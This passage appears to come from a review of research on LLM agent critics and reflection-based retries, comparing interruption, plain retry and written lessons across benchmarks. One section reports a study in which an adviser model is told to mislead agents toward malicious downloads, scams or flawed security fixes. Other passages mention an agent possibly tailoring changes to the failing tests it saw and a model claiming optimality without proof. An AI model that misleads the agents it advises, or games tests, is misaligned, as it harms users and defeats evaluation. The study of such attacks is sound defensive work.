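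The researchers also estimated two upper limits for each agent on HotPotQA. The first assumes a perfect predictor that interrupts only attempts that would otherwise fail. The second assumes that the agent finishes two attempts and a perfect judge picks the better one.

| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 57.0% | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Perfect failure prediction | 64.7% (+7.7) | 75.0% (+4.7) | 68.0% (+4.0) |
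| Perfect choice between two attempts | 68.0% (+11.0) | 77.0% (+6.7) | 75.0% (+11.0) |

With perfect prediction, $d$ is zero and the gain is $pr$. Dividing each gain by the agent's failure rate $p$ gives recovery rates $r$ of 18%, 16% and 11%. Interruptions therefore rescued the agent less than a fifth of the time when it would otherwise have failed. This supports the paper's claim that better prediction alone would gain little.

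Prediction still matters. A perfect predictor would have raised MiniMax's score nearly 30 points above its score with the real critic, mostly by avoiding harm.

A larger critic did not predict failure any better. The researchers trained four versions with 14 billion parameters on the same kind of data, and the best had an AUROC of 0.927. They suspect that the training data covered too few kinds of tasks. They didn't test a frontier model as the critic, or any critic that gives reasons for its judgment or suggests a better action, so such critics might do better.

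### Why early interruptions did most of the harm

Vasudev and colleagues report that in every disrupted case, the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, one question asked which Cantonese slang term can mean "ghost man" and also refer to Westerners. Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", but after three interventions it returned Chinese characters instead of the required English form. Another question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer, but the critic objected, so Qwen began a search. The critic then objected to the search too, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering.

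MiniMax ran out of steps especially often. It gave no answer to 3.3% of HotPotQA questions without the critic and 46.1% with it. Part of the 26-point loss may therefore come from the step limit, since an agent with more steps might have returned to its first answer.

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent that answers correctly usually does so within two steps, most disruptions will fall within those steps no matter when the critic acts. Still, there is good reason to expect early interruptions to do harm on this kind of task, because an agent that has the correct answer at step one gains nothing from another look, and an objection gives it a reason to doubt that answer.

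One remedy is to make the critic wait. Intervening only after step 5 lowered Qwen's score on HotPotQA by 4 points, a smaller drop than most of the other rules caused. But on ALFWorld, where interruptions had helped, the same delay removed the gain. The success rate was 5.8% both without a critic and with late warnings, and 4.3% when the program undid late actions. A delay therefore protects quick successes, but the critic can then intervene too late to help an agent that goes wrong early.

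Another reason to wait is that agents often fix their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of computer-use and web agents. Without help, the agents fixed 54.8% of the computer-use errors and 32.8% of the web errors. The median repair took two steps on the computer-use tasks and three on the web tasks. A critic that correctly flags an error can therefore interrupt an agent that would have fixed it anyway.

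Waiting for the agent to recover has drawbacks, because some repairs took dozens of steps and many errors were never fixed. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It was right in 74% to 77% of cases, depending on the agent. They ran no interventions, so their results don't show whether acting on these predictions would raise the success rate.

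The text that an interruption leaves behind may do some harm by itself. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused ALFWorld attempts partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The state of the household and the number of remaining actions stayed the same, yet success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 points. The same amount of neutral text also lowered success, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The record of failure lowered it by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points.

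Like a failed action, a critic's warning adds text about failure to the agent's context. When Wang and colleagues deleted the latest failed action from the history, success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points. An intervention that undoes an action might therefore work better if it also removes the action from the agent's context.

### What the agent receives with the objection

In the study by Vasudev and colleagues, the standard warning said only that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider. In one of two variations tested on HotPotQA, the researchers removed this text. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 52.0% and GLM's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

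Replacing the warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model had a larger effect. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The prompt for this feedback included an instruction for the agent to stop and try a different approach. An agent that follows such instructions will do worse the more often the critic is wrong.

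Critics have raised success elsewhere when they gave the agent information it could use. SAG's critic named another valid action, and the shell agents that received scores could combine them with the output of each command. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a coding agent finished a patch and then revised it using feedback from tests, which raised the share of problems it solved from 68.3% to 72.6%.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) separates the warning from what comes with it. The agents worked with tools that could fail without an error message. Two agents each attempted 57 workflows, and in two conditions they received a warning after every tool result:

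| What the agent received | Workflows completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 |
| Warning alone | 30 |
| Warning with a list of tools that could repair the problem | 43 |

The warning alone made almost no difference. The list helped, although most of the gain over no warning came from one of the two agents. Timing mattered little here too. In a separate comparison that Zhang and Chang summarise, warnings timed by a detector beat the same number of warnings at shifted times by only 0.88 points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14).

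Their review includes a similar result for coding agents. A system called RestartSmart restarted attempts that seemed likely to fail. The success rate was 66.6% without intervention, 66.8% when the agent restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when it restarted with its edits preserved. Both kinds of restart used the same warning level, so the gain came from keeping the edits. A developer can raise $r$ or lower $d$ in the formula by changing how the system responds to a warning, without changing the critic.

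### Choosing among finished attempts

A critic that judges only finished attempts can't disrupt one in progress. The upper limits above favour this approach for all three agents, though the comparison is generous to it because a second attempt roughly doubles the cost of running the agent. The approach also requires actions that the agent can safely repeat, which is true of drafting a program but not of issuing a refund.

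The perfect judge is also a strong assumption. Vasudev and colleagues tested their real critic on HotPotQA questions where one attempt had succeeded and another had failed. It chose the successful attempt in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. The combined result, 9 of 19, is about chance, though the sample is tiny. The OpenHands critic, trained on records of real coding work, chose better than chance, so the approach can work with a suitable critic.

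The same limits roughly indicate how much chance affects these comparisons. If both of Qwen's attempts ran without a critic, a gain of 11.0 points means that Qwen answered about 11 questions in 100 correctly only on the first attempt, and as many only on the second. In one matched run, the critic seemed to disrupt 11 tasks and recover 7, but two runs without a critic might have differed on at least as many tasks.

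*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why signals improve once an attempt is complete. Five models stated their confidence after every step of long research tasks. Their stated confidence predicted the final result with an average AUROC of 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. No other measure tested, including several based on token probabilities, did better at the halfway point.

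The agents often changed direction, which made their earlier confidence irrelevant. In one task, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The fourth search led to the right person, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. A critic that intervened at 55% would have interrupted the search that worked.

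Li and colleagues then compared two existing ways to act on low confidence. One made the agent pause and replan during the attempt. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models tested, on all three sets of questions. The methods also give the agent different instructions, so the advantage may not come entirely from letting it finish.

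Waiting may be less useful in coding, where an early action can change files and constrain everything that follows, making a mistake harder to recover from. A critic also has more information to use on command-line tasks, where confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 across three models.

### Following advice that the agent rates as harmful

Agents can also follow a bad objection even when they can recognise it as bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models advice from a second model during three kinds of task. The agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best of four online listings when one was a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

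Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67.2% to 74.4%. Helpful advice raised success rates by 19.9 percentage points on average, and harmful advice lowered them by 40.6. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting harmful advice.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful advice received an average rating of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The ratings therefore distinguished harmful from helpful advice, but the agents' choices didn't reliably reflect that distinction.

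To make use of the ratings, Robinson and colleagues split the decision into three separate calls. One extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third chooses an action without seeing any advice. A program then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\tau\,\mathbf{1}[a=a_{\text{own}}]+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[a=a_{\text{advised}}]$$

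Here $\tau$ is the agent's estimated success rate when it works alone, and $\lambda$ is an estimate of how useful the adviser is. $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and changes with each rating. If the two actions differ, the program follows the advice only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\tau$.

The method regained 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to harmful advice, but gave up 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from helpful advice. After one positive rating $v$, $\lambda$ becomes $0.5+0.25v^2$. With $\tau$ at 0.7, the program follows the advice only if that rating exceeds 0.89, and the average rating for helpful advice raises $\lambda$ only to 0.57. The agent makes a single decision in the shopping and coding tasks, so the program rarely follows the adviser there. A simpler fix, a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative, regained 18.1 points and gave up 15.6.

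An ordinary critic should do less damage than this adviser, because its mistakes aren't designed to lead the agent to the worst option. The evidence also comes from only 24 tasks. But the same separation could protect an agent from false alarms, since the agent would choose its action before reading the objection. A developer could start $\lambda$ above or below 0.5, based on how often the critic's past objections were right.

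## Written reflection between attempts: Reflexion and its successors

A critic that interrupts an attempt can make an agent fail when it would have succeeded. Reflexion, a method from 2023, avoids this by waiting until the attempt has failed. A language model then writes an explanation of what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. The agent might have succeeded on its second try anyway, so the explanation is only useful if agents succeed more often with it than when they retry without it.

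### How Reflexion works

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model's weights after each success or failure. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, leave the weights alone and put the lesson into the agent's prompt instead. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The agent (which they call the actor) attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often just as a pass or a fail. The evaluator can be a known answer, a fixed rule, a set of software tests or a language model.
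3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a new reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. A program adds the reflection to a memory that usually holds the last one to three.
5. The environment resets, and the agent tries again with the memory in its prompt.

In ALFWorld, the evaluator can be a rule that ends an attempt when the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result or takes more than 30 actions. Because the rule doesn't show why the attempt failed, the reflection has to explain the failure.

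One ALFWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

Shinn and colleagues describe this as correcting the agent's plan. But the agent still took the mug first on the second attempt, so the order can't have been the problem. The wrong diagnosis did no harm, and the useful part of the reflection was probably the lamp's location, which the agent had read in the game.

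### Why plain retry is the right control

Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, 20 on HotPotQA and up to 11 on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems on which GPT-4 rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. These results don't all measure the effect of the reflection.

Reflexion's ALFWorld experiment comes close to isolating what the written reflection adds to a pass/fail score. Whenever the rule ended an attempt, the comparison agent also started again, but without a reflection. It used the score only to decide whether to retry. Both agents had the same chances to succeed by luck, so the difference between their results comes from the text.

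The HumanEval figure compares Reflexion with a single attempt. A separate test on 50 hard Rust problems is more informative because it also measured the effect of removing reflections or tests. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion. When it could test and revise its programs but wrote no reflections, it still solved 60%. When it wrote reflections but had no tests, it solved 52%, apparently because it had no way to identify programs that already worked and broke some of them while revising. Each difference from 60% is only four problems, so chance could explain it.

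The evaluator also limits the method. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent wrote its own tests, and 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent reflects only after its tests fail, so it did not reflect on the wrong programs that passed.

On HotPotQA, the plain retries did suspiciously badly, which makes any other method look good by comparison. The agent never correctly answered a question it had failed on its first attempt, although the settings allowed its answers to vary. In a newer experiment described below, plain retries produced correct answers to 14 of 64 such questions.

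HotPotQA has another limitation that affects both methods equally: a program decides whether the agent should try again by checking its answer against the correct one. An agent in ordinary use has no answer key, so a critic would have to judge each answer, and it would sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, compared methods by cost instead of by number of attempts. They had GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B retry arithmetic puzzles, HumanEval problems and HotPotQA questions until they succeeded or the budget ran out. Within these budgets, simple step-by-step prompting with plain retries did better than Reflexion. But Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget, because the simple methods level off early on that benchmark.

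Plain retries also worked better when the attempts varied more. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the arithmetic puzzles. A weak result for plain retry may therefore mean only that the agent kept making nearly the same attempt.

### Correction without outside feedback

Reflexion gives the model at least a pass-or-fail result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models did not reliably correct their reasoning without external feedback.

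Small models gain little from writing themselves hints, even after seeing the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths and logic questions. After a wrong answer, each model saw the right one, wrote itself a hint that did not give the answer away, and tried again using the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Part of that gain may be luck, because the comparison was with the first answers and not with a retry without a hint. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

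Some stronger models can now improve their work without outside feedback, at least in programming, so the 2023 finding no longer holds for every model. In the code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved more problems after reviewing its own programs, although Claude Opus 4.7 did not. A second draft written from scratch might also have improved on GPT-5.5's first, but the experiment didn't include this control.

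### VRL-Bench: reflection against plain retry

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison. Three models each attempted 640 cases from MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks, and 100 shopping requests from WebShop, for a total of 2,220 cases. Each model had up to six attempts per case. The methods shared the same first attempt, so their results could differ only after a failure.

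| Tasks | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) |
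| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) |

Reflexion beat plain retry in four of the six settings, but only the 16-point gain has an interval that clearly excludes zero. The intervals are also too narrow, because they cover variation between tasks but not between repeated runs of the same model. The results rule out a large, general benefit from reflection, but it clearly helped GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues had stopped after four attempts because Reflexion showed no sign of improvement.

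The comparison matched the number of attempts, but on WebShop, Reflexion used two to four times as many tokens as plain retry. For GPT-5.4 nano, the extra tokens would have been enough for roughly 18 more plain attempts at every request that plain retry left unsolved. If plain retry had kept recovering failures at its earlier rate during those attempts, it would have overtaken Reflexion. That rate normally falls as the easier requests are solved, so the 16-point gain might or might not hold if both methods used the same number of tokens.

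Newer note-writing methods were no more dependable. Bai and colleagues adapted two of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, to learn only from failures on the current task. ACE beat plain retry in five settings and Dynamic Cheatsheet in two. With GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop, all three methods did worse than plain retry.

### Writing a reflection but not always showing it

In a second experiment, the researchers separated writing a reflection from using it. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks up to six times each and 100 HotPotQA questions up to five times each. A reflection followed each failure, but before the next attempt a program randomly decided whether to show the agent its stored reflections. The probability of showing them ranged from 100% down to 0%, which amounts to a plain retry.

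| Chance of withholding the reflections | ALFWorld success | HotPotQA success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 76.1% | 49% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 45% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 49% |
| 75% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 100% (plain retry) | 74.6% | 50% |

On HotPotQA, reflection was slightly ahead from the second attempt to the fourth but finished one point behind (interval −5 to +3). On ALFWorld, withholding the reflections a quarter of the time did best, 5.2 points ahead of always showing them. The interval for that lead was −3.7 to +14.2, so a different schedule could easily do best in another run.

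On ALFWorld, with reflection always shown, success rose quickly from 56.7% to 76.1% by the third attempt and then stopped rising. The agent failed all 96 of its later attempts at the 32 remaining tasks. Plain retry improved more slowly but was still solving new tasks on its sixth attempt. The early reflections may have helped the agent correct some mistakes but left it relying on a wrong explanation of its other failures. The 32 tasks may also have been harder than those that plain retry still had left.

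On ALFWorld, reflection solved 15 tasks that plain retry missed, and plain retry solved 13 that reflection missed. On HotPotQA, the counts were 2 and 3, respectively. Bai and colleagues see these differences as a trade-off between using what the agent has learned and exploring alternatives. But as in the matched runs with critics, some of the differences are probably due to chance, and the study doesn't report how many to expect by chance alone.

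In the ALFWorld runs that randomly withheld reflections, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 10.9% of attempts when it saw its reflections and in 37.6% when it didn't. No exact repeat succeeded in either environment. Some of reflection's benefit may therefore come from making the agent do something different, which a higher temperature might do with less compute.

An agent can change its actions and still keep a bad plan. In one WebShop task, GPT-5.4 nano had to buy a foundation in a particular shade, and it chose the right shade but the wrong product. With Reflexion, it tried another product without the shade, then bought the original product again on each of its last four attempts.

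Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², prompts the model to list several possible plans and divide the remaining attempts among them. In the foundation task, the model assigned three of its five attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the first product and none to repeating the purchase. It kept the shade, changed the product and succeeded on the next try.

VEX² beat plain retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17.0 points, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in four of them. It also beat Reflexion in all six, though only by 1 point for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop. The method changes several things at once, including how the agent's record reaches the model, so these results don't show that keeping several plans open caused the gains.

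### A diagnosis from another model

In VRL-Bench, the model that failed writes its own reflections. A stronger test would give that model a reliable account of its mistake. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting material with as little waste as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed method and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate judge, GPT-6 Astra, read the code to check that it used the prescribed method.

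The first attempt failed in 119 of 972 cases, and the researchers tried two kinds of retry on each failure. In the plain retry, the model started again from the original task. In the reflection retry, the model first read its failed program, the program's output and the judge's reasons, then wrote advice. The next attempt received this advice and the old program. One retry fixed 94 failures with reflection and 67 without it. After up to nine retries, reflection had fixed 117 and plain retries 110.

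The type of feedback seemed to matter a lot. When the judge rejected the method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a program's result was too far from the best one, the only feedback was that the result had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of the second kind. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of the 81 problems with reflection and 76 without.

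Most of reflection's overall advantage came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which often broke the instructions' rule against calling a solution optimal without proving it. On one problem it found the best possible answer but broke this rule in all ten plain attempts. With the judge's explanation, it added the missing check on its second attempt. When Cheng and colleagues counted such unproven claims as passes, reflection's lead after one retry fell from 27 cases to 8.

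This is still a benefit, because plain retry can't fix a mistake that the model makes every time. But the result is weak evidence about models that don't share Claude Sonnet 5's habit. The study ran each combination of model, problem and method only once and reports no uncertainty intervals. It also doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the old program.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the explanation more cleanly. Nemotron-3-Super wrote 64 solutions to each of 30 competition maths problems, and a panel of other models found flaws in 877 of the 1,920 solutions. Nemotron then tried again, given either a list of the steps the panel had criticised or the same list with a description of what was wrong and how serious it was.

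Accuracy on the 877 solutions was 57.6% before the retry, 71.2% with the locations alone and 76.2% with the full feedback. The explanations led to 35 more corrections of wrong answers and 9 fewer cases where the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If all the retries were independent, the 95% interval for the 5-point difference would run from about 1 to 9 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the solutions come from only 30 problems.

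That experiment shows that an explanation can help more than a location alone. It doesn't show that either beats a plain retry, because it compared only two versions and both included the earlier solution. Some of the rise from 57.6% would probably have happened anyway.

### Lessons, transcripts and a bare notice

A coding agent's failed attempt leaves behind a record of its commands and test results. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested whether a written lesson is more useful than this record. GPT-5.4 mini tried to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects, six times each, and failed 181 times. For every failure, the agent then made five separate retries with different information:

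| What the agent received | Bugs fixed | Gain over plain retry in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the failed attempt | 29.8% | – |
| Shortened transcript of the attempt | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) |
| Test results extracted by a program | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) |
| Lesson and test results | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) |

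None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model wrote its lesson from the same shortened transcript, so comparing the lesson with that transcript shows what summarising adds. The lesson did 1.7 points worse than the transcript, with an interval from −8.7 to +4.9, and required an extra model call. With the larger GPT-5.4, the lesson did 3.5 points worse, again well within chance. In 2023, by contrast, Shinn and colleagues found that a reflection beat the latest transcript by 8 points on HotPotQA.

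In 92.8% of cases, the lessons named a file that the real fix changed. But in 95% of the failed attempts that edited any files, the agent had already found the right one, so the lesson added little new information.

In every version except the plain retry, the agent also learned that its previous attempt had failed. Ye and colleagues tested this notice alone in another set of retries, and it made no significant difference. With GPT-5.4 mini, retries with the transcript fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the bugs than retries with only the notice, with an interval from 4.2 to 20.0. This was the only significant result among 12 planned comparisons, and the run stopped before it had covered all the failures.

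Successful retries with the transcript also failed other tests more often. The main results count a bug as fixed if the tests for that bug pass. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 11 of the 71 successful retries with the transcript failed other tests that the real fix passes, compared with 3 of 67 with the lesson and 3 of 54 plain retries. On this stricter measure, the lesson was slightly ahead, with a gain of 7.2 points over plain retry compared with 5.0 for the transcript. The agent may have aimed its changes at the failing tests it had seen, but the counts are small and the researchers added this check after seeing the main results.

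An agent's explanation of its own failure can also mislead it. Ye and colleagues describe work by Dixit and colleagues in which ALFWorld agents stored confident but wrong readings of the task and kept acting on them. In the tasks where the agents had got stuck, mentions of the correct object rose from 0% to 86% when a program replaced their diagnoses with signals taken directly from the failed attempts. Mentioning the right object doesn't complete the task, but an agent that never mentions it will probably keep failing.

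### Feedback from someone else's failure

A helpful message need not be about the failure that came before it. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifted and stacked cubes. A rule-based checker sorted each failure into one of 14 types and selected a prepared instruction, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model had up to five retries for each of 252 failures:

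| What the model read before each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra (plain retry) | 68.3% |
| Instructions for its own type of failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions for other failures on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed instruction for the task | 86.1% |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
| Its failed program, with instructions and a request to edit it | 21.4% |

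The matched instructions beat plain retry by 17.1 points (interval 9.9 to 24.2), but instructions from other failures worked about as well. The gain is therefore not strong evidence that the model was learning from its own mistakes. The interval for the difference between matched instructions and those from other failures runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a small benefit from matching is still possible.

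The model evidently lacked some general advice about the task. In another test on 700 new scenes, giving it the fixed instruction from the beginning raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. Success after six attempts was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the model received the matched instructions only after a failure. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the advice may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a developer who sees a large gain from reflection should check whether adding one sentence to the original prompt would produce the same gain.

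In an earlier version of the test, the model did worse with its own critiques than with no feedback. It read its failed program and the execution log, then wrote up to six sentences about what to change. It recovered 56.0% of failures this way, compared with 70.6% when it retried without feedback. If the two sets of runs were independent, the interval for this 14.6-point loss would be about 6 to 23 points. The log gave the model outside information, but that didn't ensure a useful diagnosis.

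Good advice for one task can also be bad for another. The usual instruction was to grasp an object at its centre, but one task required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim. The prepared instructions lowered recovery on that task from 97.5% to 82.5%, a drop of 15.0 points (interval 2.5 to 27.5). Aphale and Singh think the wrong grasping advice caused the drop.

### The cost of seeing the failed attempt

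In that table, the model did worst when it saw its failed program and had to edit it, though the study didn't separate the effect of seeing the program from that of the request to edit. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated such ingredients in mathematical proofs. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof and report errors. For each problem, they took one failed proof and varied what the model saw before trying again. A problem counted as solved if any of four new attempts succeeded:

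| What the model saw with the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof (plain retry) | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Both, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Both, with the failed proof and a wrong error message | 27 | 12 |
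| Both, with the error message only | 41 | 30 |
| Both, with a wrong error message only | 47 | 32 |
| Both, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The wrong messages came from other problems but had a similar length and type of error.

Showing each model its own failed proof lowered the share of problems solved by 9.0 percentage points for Qwen and 15.3 for DeepSeek-Prover, compared with the notice alone, and both intervals exclude zero. A failed proof of another theorem had no such effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Qwen copied its own failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. This copying may have caused the drop, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

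The right error message largely reversed this damage for Qwen. When the prompt included the failed proof, Qwen's solve rate was 7.8 percentage points higher with the right message than with a wrong one (interval 1.8 to 13.8). Most of the benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used an obsolete version of Lean. When the prompt left out the failed proof, the right message was no better than a wrong one.

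DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from receiving the correct error message. Many of its errors involved names that had changed since the version of the mathematical library it was trained on. An accurate message that a name doesn't exist is little help to a model that hasn't learned the new name.

No form of feedback clearly beat plain retry, and longer runs didn't help. Li and Li gave each model 11 problems and up to 64 attempts, with ten runs per problem. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it kept its failed proofs and their error messages, compared with 62.8% for plain retry. The interval for the difference runs from −41.8 to +5.3 points, so it includes zero. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with the failed proofs and error messages and 75.3% with plain retry, and the interval for that difference lies well below zero.

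### When a reflection is worth writing

These experiments partly support the idea that reflection helps when it includes a diagnosis from outside the model. The judge's explanations helped in *DecompGym*, and the panel's helped with competition maths. But GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points on WebShop from reflections it wrote itself, using only the pages it had seen and a final score. And Lean's error messages, though external and accurate, didn't make repair better than a fresh start.

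A simple calculation accounts for more of the results. Let $p$ be the chance that a plain retry succeeds and $c$ the chance that a reflection is right. Let $u$ be the chance of success after a right reflection and $v$ the chance after a wrong one. If $u$ is greater than $v$, reflection beats plain retry when

$$cu+(1-c)v>p,\quad\text{or}\quad c>\frac{p-v}{u-v}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time after a correct reflection and 10% of the time after a wrong one. If a plain retry succeeds 20% of the time, the reflection needs to be correct only 20% of the time to match it. If a plain retry succeeds 50% of the time, the reflection needs to be correct 80% of the time.

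A diagnosis from outside can raise $c$, and it helps most when $p$ is low. Claude Sonnet 5's unproven claims are a good example, since plain retries kept repeating the mistake and the judge's explanation was reliable. The nut task is close to the opposite, because plain retries nearly always succeeded and the prepared advice was wrong. Showing the agent its failed attempt can lower both $u$ and $v$, which would explain why an accurate error message wasn't enough in the Lean experiments.

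The *VRL-Bench* results are less consistent. On WebShop, reflection hurt GLM-4.7-FlashX, the model whose plain retries recovered the most failures (25.4%, against 9.8% and 15.3% for the other two). On MiniWoB, though, GPT-5.4 nano had the highest recovery rate with plain retries and also gained the most from reflection. Its reflections may have been more accurate than the other models', but the study didn't measure their accuracy.

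A developer could estimate $p$ from one or two plain retries and request a diagnosis only if the same failure returned. The agent would then see the diagnosis but not its old attempt. None of these experiments tests that combination.
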